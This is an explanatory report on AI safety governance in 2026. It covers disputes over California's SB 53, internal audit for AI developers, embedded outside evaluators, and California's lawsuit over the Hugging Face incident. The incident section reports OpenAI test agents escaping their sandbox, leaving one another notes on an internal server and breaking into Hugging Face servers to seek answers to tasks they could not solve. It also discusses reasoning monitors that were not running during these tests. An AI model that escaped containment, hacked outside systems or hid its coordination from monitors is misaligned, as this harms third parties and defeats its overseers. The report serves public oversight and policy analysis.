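The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Its February 2026 complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released without certain safeguards. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required those safeguards for a model with such strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

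Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the wording was clear. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* adds that OpenAI admits it has no robust way to test for the kind of independence in question, and that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a company releases a model.

In May, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as its framework under SB 53. The Midas Project's second complaint, in September, concerned the models OpenAI had released since then, including GPT-6 Astra.

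The promise covers four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger for each risk except manipulation. For instance, a model reaches the second tier for loss of control if it is about as capable as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by people who monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for the three risks with tiers and documents the results in a report on each model.

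SB 53 legally requires OpenAI to do what its framework describes and, when it releases a model, to publish a summary of the assessments and their results.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published no tier for any of the four risks with GPT-5.6 or Astra. It instead assessed both models under the older Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra's hacking skills "critical", the highest level. But the Midas Project says that framework has no category for loss of control, and OpenAI's models had just escaped from a test. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Forlini that a company can choose its own rules but must then follow them.

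OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. The company called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with particular regulations.

The complaint is stronger for some of the four risks than for others. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the missing tiers matter little, because the two documents describe the dangerous levels in very similar terms and a reader can match them. OpenAI never set any tiers for manipulation, an EU concern that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover.

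Loss of control is the serious part. OpenAI's best defence is that it promised to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and that it called most of those for loss of control "exploratory". In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI also discussed whether people can still monitor the model's reasoning, and found the model less likely than its predecessor to take destructive actions in realistic tests. OpenAI could argue that these tests were the assessment, but then it could easily have said which tier Astra had reached. If it never made an overall assessment, it didn't do what its framework describes.

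Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. The Midas Project cannot itself sue for the money, and after the group's first complaint, the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. In November 2026, California sued over the Hugging Face incident. The cover of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws.

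### Why vague promises are safer

The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had described its tiers in some detail. If a developer's framework says, "We test every model for the ability to deceive its monitors before release and publish a score," a developer that skips the test has broken its framework and could owe $1 million. Another developer that wrote only, "We assess this risk where appropriate," could skip the same test and probably still comply, though its model would be no safer. Lawyers advising either company on its next framework will therefore recommend the vaguer wording.

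OpenAI's framework contains many sentences of that kind. On outside assessors, one of the ten compulsory subjects, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which does not oblige it to do so. The more specific Preparedness Framework is now a separate document. This has an innocent explanation, since California and the EU define risks differently and a company may want one document that satisfies both. But the separation makes a breach of OpenAI's more demanding promises harder to punish under SB 53, unless OpenAI also misleads people about it.

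Developers' promises have become weaker. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. SB 53 doesn't deserve much of the blame, because competition is enough to explain the change and a $1 million fine is too small to scare these companies into making vaguer promises. If California raised the fine without changing anything else, companies would have a stronger incentive to keep their promises, but also to make only promises that are easy to keep.

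The required content is supposed to limit this. A company cannot leave out any of the ten subjects, and the attorney general could argue that a framework with an empty paragraph on one of them is not a "compliant document". However, SB 53 only requires a developer to describe its approach, and "we may consult experts" does describe one. The European code goes further by requiring measurable risk tiers. California could do the same, and also require developers to specify a test for each threshold, the result that triggers action, and the action. A company could still set its thresholds too high, but everyone could see where they were and whether it had respected them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, treats the right level of detail as one of the main choices California still has to make.

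Market pressure could also reward precise commitments. A bank that relies on a model might want a commitment it can write into a contract, and a researcher choosing between two employers might prefer the one that makes specific commitments. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which disclose embarrassing facts that no law required it to reveal, suggest that some companies see an advantage in being precise. But most customers will never read a safety framework, and those who do may care more about whether the model works.

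Comparison by outsiders is probably a stronger force. The Midas Project based its second complaint on a comparison of public documents, without needing leaks. If every large developer must cover the same ten subjects, critics can compare the vaguest answer with the most specific one, and the 30-day rule makes it difficult to weaken a promise quietly. Published frameworks give outsiders something to examine, which helps because they can't observe an AI company's conduct as directly as neighbours can smell a pulp mill.

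The most direct solution is for the government to write the important promises itself. In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency, after consulting outside experts, recommended that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards, with independent testing throughout training and release. Developers could not avoid these standards by rewording their own frameworks. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also lists an emergency power to shut down dangerous models. In August, OpenAI had asked California for rules that go beyond reporting, which prompted worries about the effect on smaller competitors, according to Fortune (2026).

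The state can write good standards only if it knows enough. Ziosi warns that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective rules, and sees SB 53 as a way to gather evidence first. That argument was good in 2025 but is weaker now that models have broken into other organisations' computers. It still applies to dangers that nobody knows how to measure.

### When such laws change conduct

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 was similarly open-ended. It banned discrimination at work without saying exactly what employers had to do. Lauren Edelman, who studied symbolic compliance, found that many employers responded by setting up equal opportunity offices, antidiscrimination policies and internal grievance procedures. Some of these helped people, but others changed hiring and promotion little.

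In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman argued that employers have the most room to decide what compliance means when a law is ambiguous, regulates procedures more than results, and is weakly enforced. SB 53 fits that description closely. "Catastrophic risk" is hard to measure, the duties concern documents and processes, and the fines are small.

Edelman and colleagues later examined 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly treated the mere existence of such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether the structures worked. In effect, employers had helped shape the law that applied to them. The same could happen with AI if courts and regulators come to define reasonable care as whatever the leading developers put in their frameworks. SB 53 slightly encourages this by requiring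 developers to describe how they use "industry-consensus best practices", which developers largely create.

The alternatives to such a law are not obviously better. *Management-Based Regulation* (Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, 2003) compares laws that make companies analyse their own risks and write plans to control them, as many food safety rules do, with laws that prescribe the technology or set a limit on the harm. Prescribing technology works badly when companies differ a lot and know far more than the regulator. A limit on harm is useless if nobody can measure the harm in time. Both problems are severe in AI, so requiring companies to plan may be the best a government can do until the tests improve.

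Requiring companies to write plans can change what they do. Lori Bennear (2007) compared factories in American states that required pollution-prevention plans with factories elsewhere, and found that the requirement cut releases of toxic chemicals by roughly 30%, even though most of those states did not require factories to carry out their plans. Writing a plan probably made managers notice waste that was costing them money. The result is less encouraging for AI, because a developer that looks hard for dangers will often find a reason to delay a product rather than a way to save money.

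It also matters whether a particular person is responsible for the plan. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) tested Edelman's worry on about 700 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training and performance reviews for managers did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Making staff or a committee responsible for the goal did considerably more, and also made the training work better. This supports the European approach of making a company assign responsibility for each part of its risk management, whereas SB 53 requires only a description of "internal governance practices".

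The regulator also has to be able to tell a good plan from a bad one. The ice cream maker Blue Bell had safety manuals and regular government inspections but still sold contaminated food. The EU's AI Office can test a model and order changes, so it can check more than the written framework if it hires enough people who understand the technology. California's attorney general can investigate and sue, but mostly after something has gone wrong. Even good results may not last, since the effect Bennear measured seemed to fade after about six years.

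## Internal checks: risk committees, audit and outside assessors

A government that requires safety plans still depends on people inside the company to notice when the plans aren't working. Banks and airlines often divide this work among three groups, in a model called the three lines of defence. The first line takes on a risk, the second supervises it, and the third consists of independent auditors who report to the board. The EU's code of practice asks for a similar division. AI developers have adopted parts of the model, and in the autumn of 2026 two of them also began giving outside assessors desks in their offices.

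### Who sits in each line

The three lines model became popular after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, when regulators started recommending it to banks. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their organisation used it. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) found no sign that the large technology companies or the AI laboratories used the model, and explained how they could.

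| Line | Who, at an AI developer | Reports to | Failures it should catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Research leads and product managers, up to the chief technology or science officer | The chief executive and the board | Dangers in their own projects |
| Second | A risk team under a chief risk officer, and the legal and compliance team | The chief executive and the board's risk committee | Mistakes the first line lacks the expertise to see, and weak tests |
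| Third | Internal audit | The board's audit committee | Safeguards that work only on paper, and risks that nobody owns |

Some risks have no owner because two teams each assume the other is dealing with them. Schuett therefore wants one executive to head the first line of defense, since sharing responsibility tends to dilute it.

Schuett advises companies not to rely on their technical safety, ethics or policy teams as the second line. Those teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for managing risk, although outsiders tend to assume that a safety team is. For example, a researcher who invents a better test for deception may not be responsible for checking whether anyone runs it before a launch.

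AI laboratories most clearly lacked the third line, internal audit. Outside directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from the executives they supervise, so Schuett argues that directors need an independent ally inside it. Google and Microsoft already have internal audit departments and could add people who understand AI. A smaller developer could start by giving the job to one person, as long as the board, not the chief executive, decides whether that person keeps it.

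### One release through the three lines

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that writes software. The developer's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve at least half of a set of hacking tasks. The research lead, who is in the first line, tests the model. It solves 20% of the tasks, so the research lead proposes releasing it without the extra safeguards.

The chief risk officer's team, in the second line, notices that the model had only one attempt at each task, whereas a criminal could let it try ten times. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, the model would succeed at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But tasks vary in difficulty, and a model that fails a hard one will often fail it again, so the team asks for a new test instead of relying on the formula. In that test, the model solves 55% of the tasks when given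 ten attempts at each. The risk officer recommends the extra safeguards, and can go to the board's risk committee if the chief executive refuses.

The auditors, in the third line, have no say in this release, so that they won't be checking their own decisions when they review it later. Six months later they look at the last six releases and find that in four of them, the version the company tested differed slightly from the version customers received. Each project team had thought its own case was harmless. The auditors report this to the audit committee, which can make management fix the process.

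The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found a way around the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). An internal auditor could have checked the fix without waiting for anyone to grant access.

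OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does roughly the second line's job, but some of its members may be judging work that their own teams did.

### What internal auditors would examine

Gomez and colleagues divide what an audit could cover into three levels. At the model level, auditors would check whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect how the model actually behaves and whether its filters block harmful requests. At the system level, they would check who can use unreleased models, how well the company protects them from theft, and whether its monitoring would detect an incident. At the governance level, they would examine who can approve a release, who can override an objection, and how concerns reach the board.

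Model audits give the most direct information about danger, but they need scarce experts, can delay a launch, and go out of date when someone finds a new way around the filters. Governance audits are cheaper and their results last longer. A company with no audit function should probably start with governance audits, since an experienced auditor from another industry could do most of the work.

The auditors' work would have five stages. They first learn how the company operates, then identify and assess its risks. Next they list everything they could audit (the "audit universe") and draw up a plan from the list. Finally they carry out the audits and report the results. The head of audit proposes the plan and the board approves it, so an executive can't quietly drop an awkward subject.

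Developers release a major model about every 110 days, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite. An auditor who examined the filters once a year would therefore miss two out of three releases, though a yearly check might be enough for decision rights that seldom change. So *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* recommends auditing different subjects at different frequencies.

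Secrecy also makes auditing difficult. Letting an auditor read the training code adds one more person who could leak it, but without access the auditor may have to take the engineers' word for what it does. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit on the company's staff, who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs and gives each only the access the job requires. Sensitive material could stay in a secure room, and access could expire when the job ends.

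### Risk officers and boards with binding powers

The Federal Reserve requires the largest American banks to have a risk committee on the board and a chief risk officer who reports to both that committee and the chief executive. Reporting to the committee matters most when the chief executive is the problem, but it is useless if nobody holds the job. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, and it failed the following March.

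Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out its safety policy, is close to a risk officer. In October 2024 the company gave the role to Jared Kaplan, a founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan understood the models far better than a risk manager from a bank would. But in Schuett's scheme the chief science officer heads the first line, so one person was both running the research and supervising its risks. Anthropic could separate the two jobs without changing its charter.

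Schuett suggests that an ethics board could also take on part of the third line's work if it is independent of management. Google's short-lived council could only advise, but a company can make such a board's decisions binding. Meta promised to follow its Oversight Board's rulings on whether particular posts should stay up. The board consists of outsiders, and Meta funds it through a separate trust. Meta may still reject the board's broader policy recommendations, so only the less important decisions are binding. For an AI developer, the equivalent of a ruling on one post might be a ruling on whether one model meets the company's published standard. Delaware law allows a company's charter to give directors' powers to other people, so the main obstacle is getting founders and investors to agree.

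A more ambitious design has two boards, one for the business and one with authority over safety alone. German companies offer a partial precedent, because their supervisory board appoints and dismisses the management board and nobody may sit on both. OpenAI's two boards, by contrast, share most of their directors. A separate supervisory board can still miss serious problems. The German payments company Wirecard had one and still reported €1.9 billion in cash that apparently never existed.

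A two-board AI company would also need a rule about who decides what counts as safety. Cutting the price of a model, for example, is a business decision that might also greatly increase the number of people misusing it. If the business board could decide which matters counted as safety, it could avoid nearly any veto. Letting the safety board decide would solve this, though it would cause some interference in ordinary business.

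### Banks that failed with three lines in place

Many of the banks that have suffered scandals had all three lines. JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on trades made in its London office. A US Senate investigation found that the unit responsible had exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times in four months. In January the bank had adopted a new risk model that roughly halved the unit's measured risk, which let the traders carry on. An AI developer's auditors should therefore be suspicious when the company redefines a danger threshold just as its models approach it.

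Critics whom Schuett cites attribute such failures to the incentives of each line. People in the first line earn more by taking risks, people in the second work so closely with the first that they adopt its attitudes, and auditors may lack the knowledge to object. The second line may also not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. Because "when there are several people in charge—no one really is", the extra layers can also create false confidence.

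Schuett accepts most of this but replies that the banks may have applied the model badly. That is possible, but the same could be said after any failure, which makes the model very hard to refute. Schuett also found no good study of whether the three lines reduce risk, only some support for internal audit by itself. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. The sample is tiny, and the managers' perceptions may not match the actual change in risk.

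A company can also adopt the three lines only on paper, keeping a risk register that staff update but don't use. The best protection is probably to have auditors test safeguards directly. For example, they could try to copy a model and see whether anyone notices, rather than just confirming that the company has a policy on model theft.

### Rating the written frameworks

Outsiders can't watch these checks operate, so some grade companies' written policies instead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, taken largely from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

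A company that copied the best answer to every criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%. The researchers call this the peer ceiling.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The average of the four ceilings is also 54%, which suggests that the four parts count about equally. Governance has by far the largest gap between what is typical and what at least one company has promised. Appointing a risk officer requires no scientific breakthrough, yet the median score for having one was zero. Anthropic got 75% on that criterion, Microsoft, Cohere and G42 got 25% each for mentioning a related role, and the other eight companies did not document one.

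Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. This shows the limits of rating documents, since Schuett noted that all the big technology companies seem to have an audit department. A zero may mean only that the framework doesn't mention the auditors, or that they don't look at AI. More worryingly, a company can earn points for a risk officer whom the chief executive routinely ignores, because Stelling and colleagues assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. Risk culture, one of the governance topics, is especially hard to judge from a document the company wrote about itself.

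Anthropic and OpenAI have since published new frameworks, so the scores are best read as a record of what companies were willing to promise in 2025.

The AI Safety Index, a set of report cards from the Future of Life Institute, covers a wider range of evidence. Stelling and colleagues describe it as using 33 indicators in six domains, including governance. In December 2025 its reviewers gave their highest overall grade, a C+, to both Anthropic and OpenAI. The index relies partly on companies' own answers to a questionnaire. In one answer, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside organisations had tested early versions of its o3 model as well as the candidates for launch. This answer establishes that testing took place, but not how much the testers could see or what they were free to publish.

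### Assessors inside the company

Until recently, outside assessors mostly worked from their own offices, on terms that the developer set. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the GPT-5.6 Sol model. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several developers, METR admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and trying not to invite comparisons between the companies. Such restraint may be necessary to get access, but it deprives readers of information they would want.

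In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), the team's six members have company computers, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's risk analysis but can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

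OpenAI first published principles for outside assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, it announced agreements with four organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the company's controls, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and staff | Two reports, after OpenAI has requested redactions |
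| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | A report, but nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers on site, using Goodfire's own tools | Some findings, though the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

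Some restrictions on the assessors are much tighter than those on employees. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a concern in confidence would therefore be exposed to the company immediately, and few would take that risk after the dismissals in October.

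Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If a researcher told the assessors that a manager had ignored a failed test, but OpenAI declined to confirm this and the assessors found no record of it, they couldn't publish the claim. They could still say that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and explain how that limited their conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and employees' mistakes, but it also gives the company a good deal of control over the evidence that is hardest to find in files.

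Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not ask Apollo Research for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls its right to explain the limits on its work an essential part of the agreement. These terms are a clear improvement on needing a legal department's approval for a blog post.

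OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has the most interesting rules on disputes. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that disagreements about access or redactions go to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI nonprofit's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and will give it the complete report without redactions. The SSC's part-time members will then have detailed evidence that management hasn't selected or edited, which they usually lack. Other developers could easily copy this rule, and it would be valuable even if the public never saw the report.

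Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In response, OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for such assessments, that assessors may ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible assessors when no law required it to, but agreed that the programme fell short of what Altman had promised.

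### Assessors who depend on the company

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

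The objection about authority is correct. Bank supervisors can order a bank to change and the bank can't dismiss them, whereas METR can only publish its findings or leave.

The objection about friendship looks weaker than it did when Gyges wrote in September. In November, METR publicly questioned Anthropic's conclusion about the AI research threshold, which an evaluator afraid of annoying the company would be unlikely to do.

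Assessors can also depend on developers financially. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI had to approve the staff Transluce sent. Goodfire is a company, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire apparently declined, but Mowshowitz thinks its project resembles ordinary contract work. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. But one of its evaluators is the consulting firm Accenture, which earns money by helping businesses adopt AI and so has reasons to want the technology to look safe. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

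Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. Developers could pay into a common fund that chose the assessors, so that no assessor would lose its income by criticising the company it was examining. Only a law, however, could stop a developer from ending the assessors' access. It could also guarantee them the right to speak privately to any willing employee.

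## The Hugging Face incident and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI employees had noticed some of the same behaviour in May and June, but the tests continued. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was foreseeable and that the company had misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI says it has investigated the incident openly and that every major developer faces the same problem.

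### What happened in July

OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards because a model that refuses to hack gets a low score however skilled it is. The tests used agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment with no internet access.

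Instead, the agents began using an internal server as a message board to leave one another notes, and they found ways to reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks went looking for the answers and guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

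Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). Hugging Face found that they had also opened five customer datasets. The evaluator METR counted about 700 agents that attacked the company directly and about 1,200 that exchanged messages (Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026)). A few agents declined to join, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

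Although nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, people chose the tasks, the test environment and the amount of monitoring, and decided to carry on after the early warnings.

### Who knew, and when

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, gives a fairly detailed account of what its staff knew.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
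|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI has not explained |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to agents in a hacking test, who were using the board and moving through the network | They advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5–6 July | Responders found that someone or something had taken full control of the server that held the board | They took it offline, repaired it and restricted what agents could do with it |
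| 7 July | The flaw they had found was fixed | They resumed the hacking tests, and agents were back on the internet the next day |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the break-in | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

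The clearest chance to prevent the attack came on 27 June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The on-call staff knew that agents were communicating and going where they shouldn't, and could have recommended stopping the test.

The response on 5 July was more serious, but the leaders in charge did not know about the message board, so they repaired a security flaw without asking why hundreds of agents were using the server to talk to each other. If the team that saw the board in May had told them, they would have had a good reason to keep the tests off for longer. OpenAI has not said why this information didn't reach them.

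Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, KQED reported. OpenAI noticed only well after that, when the FBI had already been told, according to Reuters reporting in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The actions of OpenAI's agents against Hugging Face never set off an alarm at the company. The alert of 19 July concerned a separate attack, in which agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems.

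OpenAI had automated monitors that checked models' reasoning for signs of misconduct. It ran them on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, which it considered the riskiest work, but not on these hacking tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is probably true, but OpenAI improved those monitors by studying this incident, so the claim doesn't show how well the monitors would have worked in July.

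OpenAI published two accounts on the same day. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", whereas the blog post says that they "should have", which comes much closer to admitting fault. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for security professionals, also says that there were significant gaps in monitoring and governance, and that the report left open what standards the industry should adopt.

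### What California alleges

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the lawsuit on 16 November in the Superior Court in San Francisco. It names the OpenAI Foundation, which is the controlling nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business. It also lists 100 unnamed defendants, a common practice that lets a plaintiff add people or companies later.

Bonta relies on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares, such as a factory polluting a river. The state's AI safety law, SB 53, would have been an awkward basis for the case because the attack mostly fell outside its definition of an incident that developers must report.

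The California Attorney General makes four main claims, all of which the state still has to prove.

California alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards by assuring the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI has conceded that its monitors were not running on these tests. The parties will probably argue in court about what exactly OpenAI had promised and whether its statements would have misled an ordinary customer.

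Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", and that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. OpenAI's technical report attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The company could hardly have predicted the particular software flaws that the agents discovered, but it didn't need to do so to realise by 27 June that agents were getting around its restrictions.

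**OpenAI's culture puts growth and speed ahead of safety.** The state says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. This would be good evidence of a reckless culture only if employees understood the warnings and carried on. Employees who missed them may simply have been busy or poorly informed.

**California alleges that OpenAI disclosed only some of the incidents.** OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta says that other targets included a foreign government's databases of health information. He also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", redacted messages and other material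 that was already mostly public.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Pusateri pointed to the company's technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards. He said OpenAI took misalignment seriously and would keep engaging "constructively" with Bonta's office.

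OpenAI's complaint that it was singled out is partly justified. Anthropic and Meta both said after the attack that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models had not escaped, because somebody had given them internet access by mistake. METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). But a risky practice is still risky when competitors share it, and OpenAI's answer does not address the warnings its own staff received.

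### What the state wants from the court

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. He also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the violations, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it counted every customer OpenAI misled, and found a million, the total would be $5 billion. Profits will be harder to calculate. A test of an unreleased model earns nothing, so the state would have to show that people paid for OpenAI's products because of its false assurances.

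The court order could matter more than the money. SB 53 doesn't let the state decide what counts as a safe test, but a judge who found a public nuisance could set conditions for OpenAI's future tests, such as outside inspection of the test environment. But judges have little experience designing such conditions, and a detailed order might be out of date within months.

Suing the Foundation is also a little strange, because a penalty would come out of money that Bonta is supposed to protect for charity. But the Foundation appoints the company's directors and can halt unsafe work, so an order requiring it to supervise the company more closely would probably benefit the public more than a fine.

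### Delaware and the other states

Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Delaware's Department of Justice had opened its own investigation and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a year after approving the company's restructuring. A subpoena is a legal demand for information and is not an accusation of breaking the law.

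Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings has a stronger interest in the answers than most other attorneys general, because she agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for conditions on safety. One condition requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions. To check whether they complied, she would first need to know whether any director took part in the decisions of June and July. If none did, OpenAI did not break that condition, but the condition did not make the tests safer either.

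Other states acted earlier, using less specific powers. Fifteen attorneys general demanded an explanation from OpenAI in August (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena over what he called OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". "Complete" goes too far, since OpenAI's monitoring produced alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and the problem was how people responded to them.

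### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team studied whether its models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, within weeks of the attack. A company spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

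Both sides say that the work now has separate senior leaders for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI adds that these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. According to Constantin, nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree mostly about whether people who work on these subjects inside existing teams still count as a Preparedness team.

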